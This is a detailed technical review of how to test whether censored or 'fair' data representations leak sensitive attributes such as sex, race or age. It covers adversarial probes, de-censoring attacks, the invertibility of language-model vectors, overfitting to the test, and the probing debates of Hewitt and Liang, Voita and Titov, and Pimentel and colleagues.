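No representation independent of *S* can keep more information. But the theorem assumes the privacy half of its guarantee, because no adversary can learn anything about *S* from a representation that is independent of it. The theorem adds that *S* can be erased without losing anything else. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on finite data may not reach either condition, so they check with held-out dependence tests and nonlinear probes, which means their method still needs a fresh adversary.

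*LEACE* gives a reason to expect no general solution. In the worst case, a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and removing it without damaging the rest would probably be as hard as breaking the encryption. Such a leak is arguably harmless if no feasible computation can exploit it, and cryptographers accept that kind of argument. A producer who tests only logistic regressions can't rely on it, because the test excludes methods that any user could run on a laptop. Restricting the family of adversaries is reasonable when the producer controls which models will read the vectors, but the bank lacks that control when it releases vectors to outside firms.

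### When a larger adversary adds little

A more flexible adversary does not always find more leaked information. *FairNVT* trains two adapters, small add-on networks, for an image model. One produces a task vector and the other a sensitive vector, to which the method adds heavy random noise. The final representation joins the two vectors. The researchers attacked it with networks of different depths, and also tried averaging several copies of the sensitive vector, each with fresh noise. They tested two encoders on celebrity photographs, one trained to predict smiling while hiding gender and the other to predict a big nose while hiding age.

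| What the adversary used | Balanced accuracy, gender | Balanced accuracy, age |
|---|---|---|
| Final representation, standard network | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Final representation, 3 hidden layers | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| Final representation, 10 hidden layers | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| Final representation, average of 5 noisy copies | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Final representation, average of 50 noisy copies | 92.3% | 76.3% |
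| Task vector alone | 68.6% | 60.4% |

Going from 3 to 10 hidden layers added only 0.3 points for either attribute. *FairNVT* interprets this as a sign that the attribute remains much harder to predict. The last row of the table makes that doubtful, because the final representation includes the task vector unchanged. An adversary that gave the noisy half no weight could have reached about 68.6% for gender, but even the network with ten hidden layers scored only 51.1%. The heavy noise apparently kept the networks from learning to ignore that half. When scores stop rising with depth, all the adversaries may be failing for the same reason.

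Averaging helped because independent noise partly cancels out. The average of 50 copies has one fiftieth of the noise variance of a single copy, so its typical error is about one seventh as large. An adversary can average only if it can get several versions of the same person's vector, for example by repeatedly submitting the same photograph to a service that draws new noise each time. A producer can prevent this by drawing the noise once for each photograph and reusing it. If the service draws new noise for every request, a test on single copies will badly understate the leak, whatever kind of network the tester uses.

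## When does near-chance accuracy hide a leak?

Even a flexible, well-tuned adversary can score near chance on vectors that reveal the attribute, and decisions made from those vectors can look fair.

### Fair decisions from leaky vectors

Cerrato and colleagues tested eight censoring methods from the field's first ten years. They searched for adversaries with automated machine learning (AutoML), which tries many kinds of classifier and keeps the best. Their six datasets cover criminal records, bank marketing, German credit files and three sets of US census data. They chose the Alaska and Hawaii census sets because AutoML predicted race from the raw features much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

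Each method trains its encoder to minimise

(1 − γ) × task loss + γ × fairness loss,

where γ sets the strength of the censoring. For each method and dataset, the researchers drew 15 random splits, picked the best of 100 settings for predicting the outcome, and retrained the encoder at eleven values of γ from 0 to 1. This gave them 7,920 encoders to attack. With the tuning, the experiment took about 225,000 model fits, and the AutoML attacks took another 110,000.

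| Method | How it censors | Kind of vector |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalises the information about the attribute in neurons that output 0 or 1 at random | Random |
| DetBinaryMI | The same, with rounding instead of random draws | Rounded |
| VFAE | Adds noise and penalises the distance between the groups' vectors | Random |
| ICVAE | Adds noise and penalises an estimate of mutual information | Random |
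| DebiasClassifier | Gradient reversal | Deterministic |
| NVP | Gathers the attribute into one number and sets it to zero | Deterministic |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Penalises the distance between the groups' vectors | Deterministic |
| LFR | Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, in a software version without random draws | Deterministic |

AutoML's scores fell toward chance as γ rose for the random and rounded vectors, but for the other four methods they stayed well above chance at many values of γ, and sometimes at all of them. On the criminal records, the gradient-reversal encoder combined accurate and equal decisions better than any other method. Its decisions became fair at high γ, but AutoML could still predict ethnicity from its vectors.

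Cerrato and colleagues suggest that weak classifiers explain such cases. If ethnicity and reoffending are correlated, a model that predicts reoffending badly will also treat the groups more equally. A model that decides by tossing a coin has no parity gap, whatever the vectors contain.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers tuned every method for task accuracy with censoring off, so other settings might have let the deterministic methods remove more information. And at γ = 1 the task loss has no weight, so an encoder could reduce the adversary to chance accuracy by giving everyone the same vector. In the cleanest comparison, between BinaryMI and DetBinaryMI, the adversary's accuracy approached chance on both, which suggests that rounding can remove the information without randomness.

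### Must a deterministic encoder keep everything?

Cerrato and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. Each layer of the encoder multiplies its input by a matrix *A*, adds a vector *b* and applies an activation function σ to every number. The theorem states that if σ is injective (one-to-one), meaning that it never gives two inputs the same output, then every layer contains exactly as much information about the attribute as the raw record:

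I(Zⁱ;S) = I(X;S).

The proof assumes that different records always get different vectors. Someone who knew the encoder could then work out the record from the vector, so the two contain the same information. According to Cerrato and colleagues, this holds even when the vector is shorter than the record.

That assumption does not follow from the theorem's conditions, because σ can be one-to-one when *A* is not. Suppose a record contains only income and sex, which are independent, and the encoder outputs tanh(income). The encoder gives sex a weight of zero, so its output contains no information about sex, even though the record includes it. This encoder is deterministic and tanh is one-to-one, so the theorem is false as stated.

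When records can vary continuously, shortening them always loses some information. A matrix that turns 100 numbers into 50 must give some different records the same output, and a standard result in topology extends this to every continuous encoder.

The claim holds when the set of possible records is finite and the weights are in general position, meaning that they avoid exact coincidences. Suppose the encoder outputs income + *w* × sex, with sex coded as 0 or 1. A man and a woman get the same number only if *w* equals the difference between their incomes. A finite set of records has finitely many such differences, so a *w* drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of matching one. One number can therefore keep every record distinct. For example, if incomes are whole pounds and *w* is 0.001, the third decimal place shows the applicant's sex.

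Censoring would push *w* towards zero, which moves the information about sex into later decimal places. The information remains in the number until it is stored with too little precision to keep those places.

Even this corrected version does little to predict how well an adversary will do on new people. If everyone in a dataset has a different record, a one-to-one encoder preserves enough to look up people already on a list, as with the face-recognition vectors, even if sex is unrelated to anything in the record. AutoML was scored on people who were not in its training data, so its scores, which the theorem alone could not have predicted, are evidence of patterns that carry over to new people.

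### Activation functions and rounding

Cerrato and colleagues name several exceptions to their theorem, including random encoders, low precision and ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU layer can give many different inputs the same output. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that preventing this takes at least twice as many outputs as inputs. Exactly twice as many is enough if the layer outputs the positive and negative parts of each number separately. Xie's *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (2026) proves that large layers with random weights need between four and seven times as many, and calculates a threshold of about 6.7.

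An encoder that compresses its input is much narrower than these widths, so a ReLU version of the gradient-reversal encoder could in principle have discarded the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues tried one, but it did not consistently discard the attribute, and AutoML's scores hardly changed with γ.

One reason may be that these widths concern all possible inputs, whereas a dataset contains only a few of them. Apart from exact coincidences, a layer of fifty ReLU neurons with random weights and *b* = 0 gives two records the same vector only if every neuron outputs zero for both. Each neuron does so with probability at most ½, so a given pair collides with probability at most 1 in 2⁵⁰. Among 10,000 applicants there are about 50 million pairs, and the chance that any of them collide is below one in 20 million. Training changes the weights, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that an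 encoder can lose information in general without losing any about the people in a dataset.

### The result on language models

For language models, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supplies the argument that the earlier theorem lacks. The inputs are texts of limited length from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many. The proof is about the vector at a text's last token (a word or part of a word) and has four steps.

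1. The distance between two texts' vectors, squared, is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a particularly well-behaved kind of smooth function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. For any two texts, some choice of weights gives them different vectors, which rules out "zero everywhere".
3. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. The same holds for all pairs together, because there are finitely many.
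4. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore keeps the texts' vectors distinct with probability one.

Exceptions exist only when someone engineers them, for instance by giving two words the same embedding. This is compatible with *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), which holds that language models are not one-to-one on arbitrary inputs but are invertible when the inputs are restricted.

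Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no two identical. They recovered texts exactly by trying candidate tokens at each position until the model reproduced the observed vector. This worked on all 100 texts they tried, each 20 tokens long, and took 28 seconds on average. The method requires the vectors at every position. Recovering a text from its last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

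This supports the corrected theorem but does not settle the question for censored encoders. The proof covers training to predict the next token. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends it to other smooth training procedures that do not collapse volume. Adversarial training might qualify, but neither paper examines it. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when an adversary fails on a language model's representations, missing information is not the reason.

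Only coarse rounding can make the vectors of different texts coincide. Von Strauss rounded the vectors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that no two texts had the same vector at 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did, from a collection of up to 100,000 texts, which still leaves nearly every text identifiable. To hide an attribute, rounding has to merge vectors from different groups on a large scale, and DetBinaryMI trains its encoder to do this.

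### Undoing the censoring

If the information is still in the vectors, a better attack may recover it. Song and Shmatikov (2019) developed one, which they call de-censoring, in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. A model "overlearns" when it is trained for one task but also learns to recognise attributes that the task does not involve. For example, an encoder trained to tell men from women in photographs also revealed people's race and, in another dataset, which of 500 individuals was in the picture. The attributes had little correlation with the tasks.

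The attacker needs some labelled inputs, such as photographs tagged by race, and the ability to run them through the censored encoder.

1. Train a separate model, with no censoring, to predict the attribute directly from the inputs. One of its inner layers gives an uncensored vector for each input.
2. Train a translator, a small network that takes the censored vector of an input and tries to output the uncensored vector of the same input. The translator's loss is the squared distance between the two.
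3. Train an adversary to predict the attribute from the translator's output.

To attack a new person's vector, the attacker runs it through the translator and then the adversary. Together, the two networks are a deeper classifier that works from the same censored vectors as an ordinary adversary. But the translator is trained on a whole vector of useful features for each photograph, rather than the single label an ordinary adversary learns from.

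Song and Shmatikov tried this against two kinds of censoring: adversarial training, and an information-theoretic method that adds random noise and penalises information about both the attribute and the input as a whole.

| Attribute and data | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial censoring: direct attack → de-censoring | Information-theoretic censoring: direct attack → de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
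| Age band, medical records | 16.00% | 32.52% | 32.00% → 32.55% (+0.55) | 26.60% → 27.05% (+0.45) |
| Race, photographs | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28% → 59.38% (+6.10) | 53.30% → 54.31% (+1.01) |
| Identity, photographs | 1.42% | 33.65% | 30.23% → 40.37% (+10.14) | 10.61% → 16.40% (+5.79) |
| Type of scene, photographs | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56% → 19.71% (+7.15) | 2.29% → 3.10% (+0.81) |
| Author, tweets | 6.93% | 38.46% | 34.27% → 36.55% (+2.28) | Not tested |
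| Author, reviews | 15.88% | 33.09% | 27.32% → 31.36% (+4.04) | Not tested |

(The gains here are differences between the accuracies. For adversarial censoring, the paper itself prints +12.24 for identity and +2.22 for tweets, which do not match.)

Under the direct attack, adversarial censoring appeared to remove 45% of the adversary's accuracy above guessing for race. With de-censoring, that figure fell to 14%. For identity, the de-censoring attack was more accurate on censored vectors than the ordinary adversary was on uncensored ones, so the "no censoring" column does not give an upper limit on leakage either.

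De-censoring gained less against the information-theoretic method. Song and Shmatikov say this is because the method discards information about the input in general, which fits the better results that Cerrato and colleagues found for random encoders. But the method usually reduced task accuracy more than adversarial censoring did. On the photographs labelled with race, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 90.4% to 88.2%, compared with 90.2% under adversarial censoring. Some information could also remain when the attack scored low. The direct attack identified the type of scene only 0.92 points more often than guessing, and de-censoring raised that to 1.73.

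### A few people fully exposed

Even the optimal adversary can have near-chance accuracy when a leak affects only a few people, because accuracy is averaged over everyone tested. Suppose the bank tests its vectors on 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and one of the fifty numbers takes a value that only 50 of the women share, perhaps because their records show maternity pay. The vectors contain no other information about sex. The best adversary guesses "woman" for those 50 and "man" for everyone else, so it is right about 5,050 of the 10,000 people, or 50.5%.

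That is one standard error above chance, and an adversary that guesses at random would do at least as well about one time in six. The bank would probably report no detectable leak, although anyone who knows about the special value can identify those 50 women with certainty. Testing more people brings the score even closer to chance if the number exposed stays the same. With a million applicants and the same 50 women, the best accuracy is 50.005%.

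Checking only the most confident guesses, as Jayaraman and Evans do, would find this leak. If the bank decides in advance to check the top 50 and all are right, luck is not a plausible explanation, because the chance of 50 random guesses all being right is 1 in 2⁵⁰.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) make the same point in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* about membership inference, a different attack that tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular record. They imagine a "name and shame" defence that reveals whether one chosen person was in the data and nothing about anyone else. This defence passes the usual tests, and it passes more easily when the tester includes more people.

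A milder version of this occurs in real models. Aerni and colleagues attacked image classifiers while allowing false alarms on only 0.1% of non-members. The attack identified 4% of members on average, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a ship on land. Finding them took 20,000 trained models. To reduce the compute needed, the paper recommends planting a few hundred records designed to be as vulnerable as the worst real ones, and scoring the attack on those alone. The bank could do something similar by measuring leakage separately for applicants with unusual careers or incomes.

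When an attribute has many values, average accuracy can also hide a leak that distinguishes two of them. Suppose the bank wants to hide which of 100 districts an applicant lives in. One number in the vector is always 1 for the first district, always 0 for the second, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for the rest. The best possible balanced accuracy is 2%, against 1% for guessing, yet anyone who knows that an applicant lives in one of the first two districts can tell which one from that number. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and Troncoso, 2020) proposes measuring the risk for the two most vulnerable secrets instead of averaging over all of them.

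### Attributes nobody tested

Near-chance accuracy in predicting sex doesn't show whether a representation leaks religion or health. The producer can test only attributes for which it has labels, and the censoring methods that Song and Shmatikov examined also need training examples with different values of the attribute. They found that encoders can learn features that distinguish races without such examples. They trained gender classifiers on photographs of people of a single race, then tried to infer race from the vectors of people of four races. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as the 62.2% for an encoder trained on all four races.

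*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that some leak of this kind is unavoidable, assuming mainly that no record determines the outcome with certainty. Suppose half the bank's applicants would repay, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best classifier using the vectors is right 80% of the time, or 1.6 times as often. Then for any factor below 1.6, there is some attribute for which seeing the vector multiplies the accuracy of an adversary who already knows the outcome by more than that factor.

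The theorem does not identify the attribute, which could be an artificial combination of facts that nobody would consider sensitive. A useful encoder may therefore still hide sex or race, but the theorem rules out a promise that its vectors reveal nothing except the outcome.

Stadler and colleagues trained encoders on face photographs labelled with 12 recognisable attributes, such as smiling, heavy make-up and gender. Each encoder learned to predict one attribute. For each encoder, they found the other attribute that leaked most and retrained with gradient reversal to hide it. Leakage of that attribute fell, but in every case an adversary could still infer some other attribute with a larger gain over baseline than the encoder achieved on its own task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. A producer who censors one attribute should therefore test the others again, since their earlier scores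 were measured on a different encoder.

### Encoders tuned to the test

A fresh adversary is no longer a fair test once the producer uses its score to design the encoder. Suppose the bank trains 100 versions of its encoder, and each leaks enough for an adversary to be right 52% of the time. The bank tests each version on a separate sample of 10,000 people and releases the one with the lowest score. By luck alone, that score will be about 50.7%. Testing the chosen version on new people would correct this error.

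Testing on new people would not help if the versions hide the attribute in different ways. Suppose 95 of the 100 leak in a form that the bank's adversary detects, and five leak just as much in a form that it misses. The bank will choose one of the five, and the same adversary will miss the leak again however many people's data it is given. The more versions the bank tries, the more likely it is to find one whose leak its test misses. Liu and colleagues sensibly choose among saved encoders by a fresh adversary's score, but the chosen encoder then needs a different adversary for its final test.

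Near-chance accuracy can hide a leak when the final adversary is weaker than the one the encoder has already learned to defeat. Song and Shmatikov inferred attributes much more accurately than Qizhe Xie and colleagues had in 2017. They explain that Xie's team trained against a neural network but then attacked the finished vectors with a logistic regression.

Work on membership inference shows that an attacker can gain a lot by studying the defence. Aerni and colleagues examined five defences, one of which randomises the confidence scores that standard attacks rely on but leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so an attacker can use the labels instead. They adapted the attack to each defence, aimed it at the most vulnerable records, and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

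The automated search that Cerrato and colleagues released as a software library is harder to evade than a few hand-picked classifiers, but if it became the standard test, developers could also tune their encoders against it. A producer can reduce this risk by keeping one group of people and one kind of adversary out of development entirely. Another option is to give the finished encoder, with a full description of how it censors, to an outside team that is free to design its own attack.

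## When does above-chance accuracy overstate a leak?

An adversary can beat chance on people it has never seen without learning anything that works outside the dataset those people came from. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019) that this had happened in the gender and age experiments on tweets. Their co-authors included Yanai Elazar, who had run the original experiments with Yoav Goldberg.

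### Rerunning the tweet experiments

Barrett and colleagues used the original code and tweets, with an encoder trained to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. They set aside 10,000 tweets by people who did not appear in the training data. They trained fresh adversaries on the remaining tweets, then tested these adversaries on the 10,000 tweets and, without retraining, on texts from other sources. Every test set had equal numbers from each group, so guessing would score 50%.

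| Test set | Gender, uncensored | Gender, censored | Age, uncensored | Age, censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| 100 other Twitter authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Another set of labelled tweets | 51.6% | 50.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
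| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The most striking drop is in the column for age without censoring, where accuracy falls from 67.9% to between 50.3% and 51.0%. The adversary's rule failed everywhere else even though nobody had tried to hide age from it.

Two censored scores don't fit the pattern. The age adversary did better on blogs than on its own collection, and the gender adversary scored 52.6% on the 100 new authors, compared with 50.9% for the uncensored encoder. Barrett and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acted merely as a regulariser, keeping the encoder from fitting quirks of its training data. If so, censoring may have left a weaker signal that transfers better to new data.

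The paper's significance marks are hard to understand. It marks 50.7% on 6,400 tweets as significant but not 52.6% on 49,600 tweets. If the tweets were independent, the first score would be 1.2 standard errors above chance and the second 11. But only 100 people wrote the larger set, so its tweets are not independent. If an adversary's successes on tweets by the same author had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error for that set would be about 1.6 points, and 52.6% would be weak evidence of a leak.

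The same correction makes the scores on the original collection less certain. If its 436 authors contributed equally, the 10,000 test tweets came from about 26 people, and the standard error at the same correlation would be about 3 points. The 67.9% for age would still be far above chance, but the censored scores of 53.7% and 53.5% might be luck. Barrett and colleagues trained ten adversaries on different halves of the training data and got nearly the same leakage each time. But they tested all ten on the same authors, so the agreement is little evidence that leakage would be similar for other people.

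### Three kinds of correlation

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a feature might predict an attribute.

- A **prevalent** correlation holds in most contexts. People who write "as a mother" are usually women, whatever they are writing about.
- A **sample-specific** correlation holds only in one domain or sample. The word "bling" might point to one age group in reviews of accessories and to another in reviews of films.
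- An **accidental** correlation is a coincidence in a finite dataset, with no real connection between the feature and the attribute.

The 2018 paper describes the patterns behind its results as sample-specific in some places and accidental in others. A sample-specific pattern would help an adversary with new people from the same source, but an accidental one would not. The uncensored age score was measured on authors the adversary had not seen, so it looks more like the result of a sample-specific pattern.

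Their other checks don't show whether the adversaries could fit noise. They shuffled the demographic labels of the test tweets and took the adversaries' score of about 50% as a sign that the adversaries were not too expressive. But any fixed set of guesses scores about 50% against shuffled labels. Testing whether an adversary can fit noise requires training it on shuffled labels.

They also asked 28 volunteers to judge the gender of authors whose tweets the adversaries had labelled correctly and confidently. On a scale from 1 (certainly a man) to 9 (certainly a woman), tweets chosen without censoring averaged 4.7 for male authors and 5.7 for female authors. The difference was in the right direction but not significant. This makes an obvious cue like "as a mother" unlikely, though an adversary may well use patterns that people don't notice.

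### Does a failed transfer mean there was no leak?

Hotel reviews differ from tweets in topic, style and length. The encoder had also learned from tweets, so its vectors for reviews may be poor in general. An adversary's rule can also fail on new texts whose vectors still reveal the attribute in a different way. For example, someone who learned from accessory reviews what "bling" suggests about a writer's age would guess badly on film reviews, but could learn the right rule from labelled film reviews. Barrett and colleagues trained no new adversaries on the new collections, so they showed only that the old rules did not transfer, not that the vectors hid gender and age.

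The 100 new Twitter authors are the best evidence for the researchers' position. The researchers gathered and labelled them in the same way as the original collection, so a change of domain is a poor explanation for the uncensored gender score of 50.9% on this group.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) met the same difficulty on a larger scale with another attribute, language learners' proficiency. They predicted proficiency from the vectors of seven embedding models, using essays from nine collections in seven languages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human ratings and 1 is perfect agreement, their classifiers averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from the collections used in training, and 0.379 on a collection left out of training. They conclude that the classifiers had picked up features of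 each collection, such as its topics, language and rating method.

However, a baseline that saw only essay length and average sentence and word length also got worse. Based on the reported margins, its score fell from about 0.45 to 0.34, roughly half as far as the classifiers' scores. So some of the loss came from the new collections being harder to predict by any method. A transfer test needs a baseline like this, which the tweet experiments lacked.

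Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the original evidence was stronger. Elazar and Goldberg had found that race leaked even more on tweets kept out of the adversarial training. But those tweets came from the same corpus and were labeled the same way, so the result does not show whether the leak extends to other samples. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the main point of the 2018 paper, that adversarial training does not always remove the information it targets.

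### What each reading implies

Whether above-chance accuracy overstates a privacy leak depends on where the attacker gets labels. Suppose a firm already knows the sex of a fifth of the applicants in the bank's release. It can train on them and predict the sex of the rest, so a sample-specific correlation is a real leak, even if the same rule would fail at every other bank. A firm whose only labels come from another bank's customers can use only correlations that also hold at the first bank. An accidental correlation doesn't help either firm predict the sex of people it has no labels for. The bank should therefore report a score for an adversary trained on its own applicants and, if it can get the data, one for an adversary trained on data from elsewhere.

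For fairness, the relevant population is the one that the decisions affect. A decision rule that copied the uncensored age adversary would produce a gap of about 36 points between the age groups on the original test tweets, and about 1 point on the blogs. Barrett and colleagues infer that the detected biases would not affect the model's decisions on new samples. That is reasonable for rules learned from the old sample and applied to a different one. It doesn't hold for a bank that draws its customers from the same towns and through the same branches every year, because the sample-specific correlation persists. It also doesn't hold for a hostile lender, who can learn a new rule from the new population.

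### Did the adversary read the attribute or learn it?

Researchers who use such classifiers, called probes, to find out what language models represent have had a related dispute. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a high score shows that the representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task from its own training data.

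Their example was part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on, from the vectors of a language model called ELMo. A probe could do well by recognising each word and remembering its usual tag. To measure this ability, they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

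selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang therefore prefer small or linear probes, whose success is better evidence about the representation. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's advantage may come only from making words easier to recognise.

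In a leakage test, people take the place of words, so a control task is equivalent to shuffling labels by person. If no person appears in both the training and test data, the adversary can't raise its test accuracy by memorising people. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same safeguard for its probes, sharing no words between training and test data, and argues that control tasks don't apply to its setting.

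Control labels are still useful when people share something other than identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a given position in a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well the probe recognises positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat this second control in all 50 cases. A bank that suspects its adversary is recognising branches could run both controls, giving each branch one random label in the first and shuffling applicants' real labels within each branch in the second.

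Selectivity is a poor measure of the amount of leakage, though. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two grammatical properties throughout a model's training, because word identity was easier to recover from the model's vectors than the properties were. The vectors still encoded the properties, and selectivity rose as training went on. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the probe other evidence had shown to be the most selective appeared the least selective on a control task. It questions the assumption that using random labels ensures a representation has no information about the control task.

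### Counting the bits it takes to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort needed to reach that accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because labels it predicts well take few bits to send. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey the probe.

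In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first *t*₁ labels cost log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, add that block to the training data and repeat. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block *i* + 1),

where pᵢ(block *i* + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the true labels in the next one. A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early.

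Suppose the bank sends the sex of 1,600 applicants in blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Without useful vectors, this takes 1,600 bits. With one encoder, an adversary trained on the first 100 people predicts sex with about 89% accuracy, which reduces the message to half a bit per person for everyone after them. The total is 100 + 1,500 × 0.5 = 850 bits. With another encoder, the adversary learns nothing until it has seen 800 people and then predicts equally well, so the total is 800 + 800 × 0.5 = 1,200 bits. Both final adversaries have the same accuracy, but only the first encoder exposes applicants to an attacker with 100 labels.

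The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | vector)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. The first term is the length of the description of the probe, and the second is the length of the description of the labels once Bob has the probe.

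On ELMo's initial word vectors, which ignore context, a neural network scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so judged by accuracy the random tags looked better represented. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, which is the opposite and more sensible ranking. Voita and Titov tried ten networks of different sizes and depths on these vectors. Accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the networks, while description length put them in the right order for all ten.

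### The reply that a better predictor is a better estimate

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) called the choice between reading a property and learning it a "false dichotomy" in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between the vector and the property. A probe's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on that information, so deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse.

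Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks because they see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. The ideal solver for random tags is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and the most common tag for any new word. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising.

An alternative to random labels is to compare the full vector with a simplified version of it. In English, BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, and vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence left 0.39, so context removed another 0.16 bits. In Basque, the measured difference was −0.06 bits. The true difference can't be negative, because BERT's vectors determine the word, so one of the two probes had fallen further short of its optimum than the other. A privacy test can use the imputation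 baseline for the same kind of comparison.

They accept an awkward consequence of their position. A one-to-one encoder keeps all the information in the text, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the encoder. They concede that the encoder may make the information easier to extract and urge researchers to define this ease more rigorously. They mention Xu and colleagues' usable information as a possible definition.

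### Attackers and interpreters

Pimentel and colleagues' view fits privacy testing, where the adversary stands in for an attacker. If an adversary correctly predicts the sex of 70% of new applicants, their privacy has suffered to that extent, however much the adversary learned from its training labels. Learning can't create a leak, since no adversary can beat chance on vectors that are independent of sex, except by luck. So a privacy tester should use the strongest adversary available and not subtract the control score from the result. A high control score is a reason to check the split. Description length is also useful here because it shows how many people's labels an attacker would need.

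Hewitt and Liang's view suits an interpreter, who wants to know how a model organises information. A large network that combines scattered hints into a prediction can be misleading about this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still presents selectivity as a check on whether a probe has exploited spurious features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features, which it defines as predictive of a concept but not causally necessary for it. An interpreter would count that reliance as a mistake, but an attacker can use a postcode that predicts ethnicity whether or not it is causally necessary.

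The two views aren't perfectly distinct. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes learning by the probe and encoding by the model as the ends of a continuum. A producer who wants to repair an encoder, not just decide whether to release it, also needs an interpreter's answer.

### Labels made from the text

An adversary's score can be inflated if the labels come from the same input as the vectors, even when the adversary is strong and the split is clean. The race labels in the tweet experiments are the main example. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built them in several steps in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*.

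1. They took 59.2 million tweets with location data and looked up the racial composition of the neighbourhood each came from, typically an area of 600 to 3,000 people.
2. They averaged these figures for each author, which gave what they call a "rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.
3. They fitted a model with a separate word distribution for each of four demographic groups. The model expects an author's words to follow the neighbourhood figures, but the words in a tweet can change its score.

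A tweet from a mostly black neighbourhood can therefore get a low score for African-American English if its words don't fit the dialect. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), which uses the same corpus, notes that a high score can come from the neighbourhood figures or from many words found only in that group's word distribution. Blodgett and colleagues designed the method to find dialect, and they point out that not all African Americans speak African-American English and that some people who aren't African American do.

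An encoder that reads the tweet reads the words that helped produce the label, so an adversary can score well by reconstructing the labelling model. Elazar and Goldberg also kept only tweets with a label confidence above 80%, which removed many of the hard cases. The higher score on unseen tweets could still come from reconstructing the labelling model, because the same model labelled those tweets.

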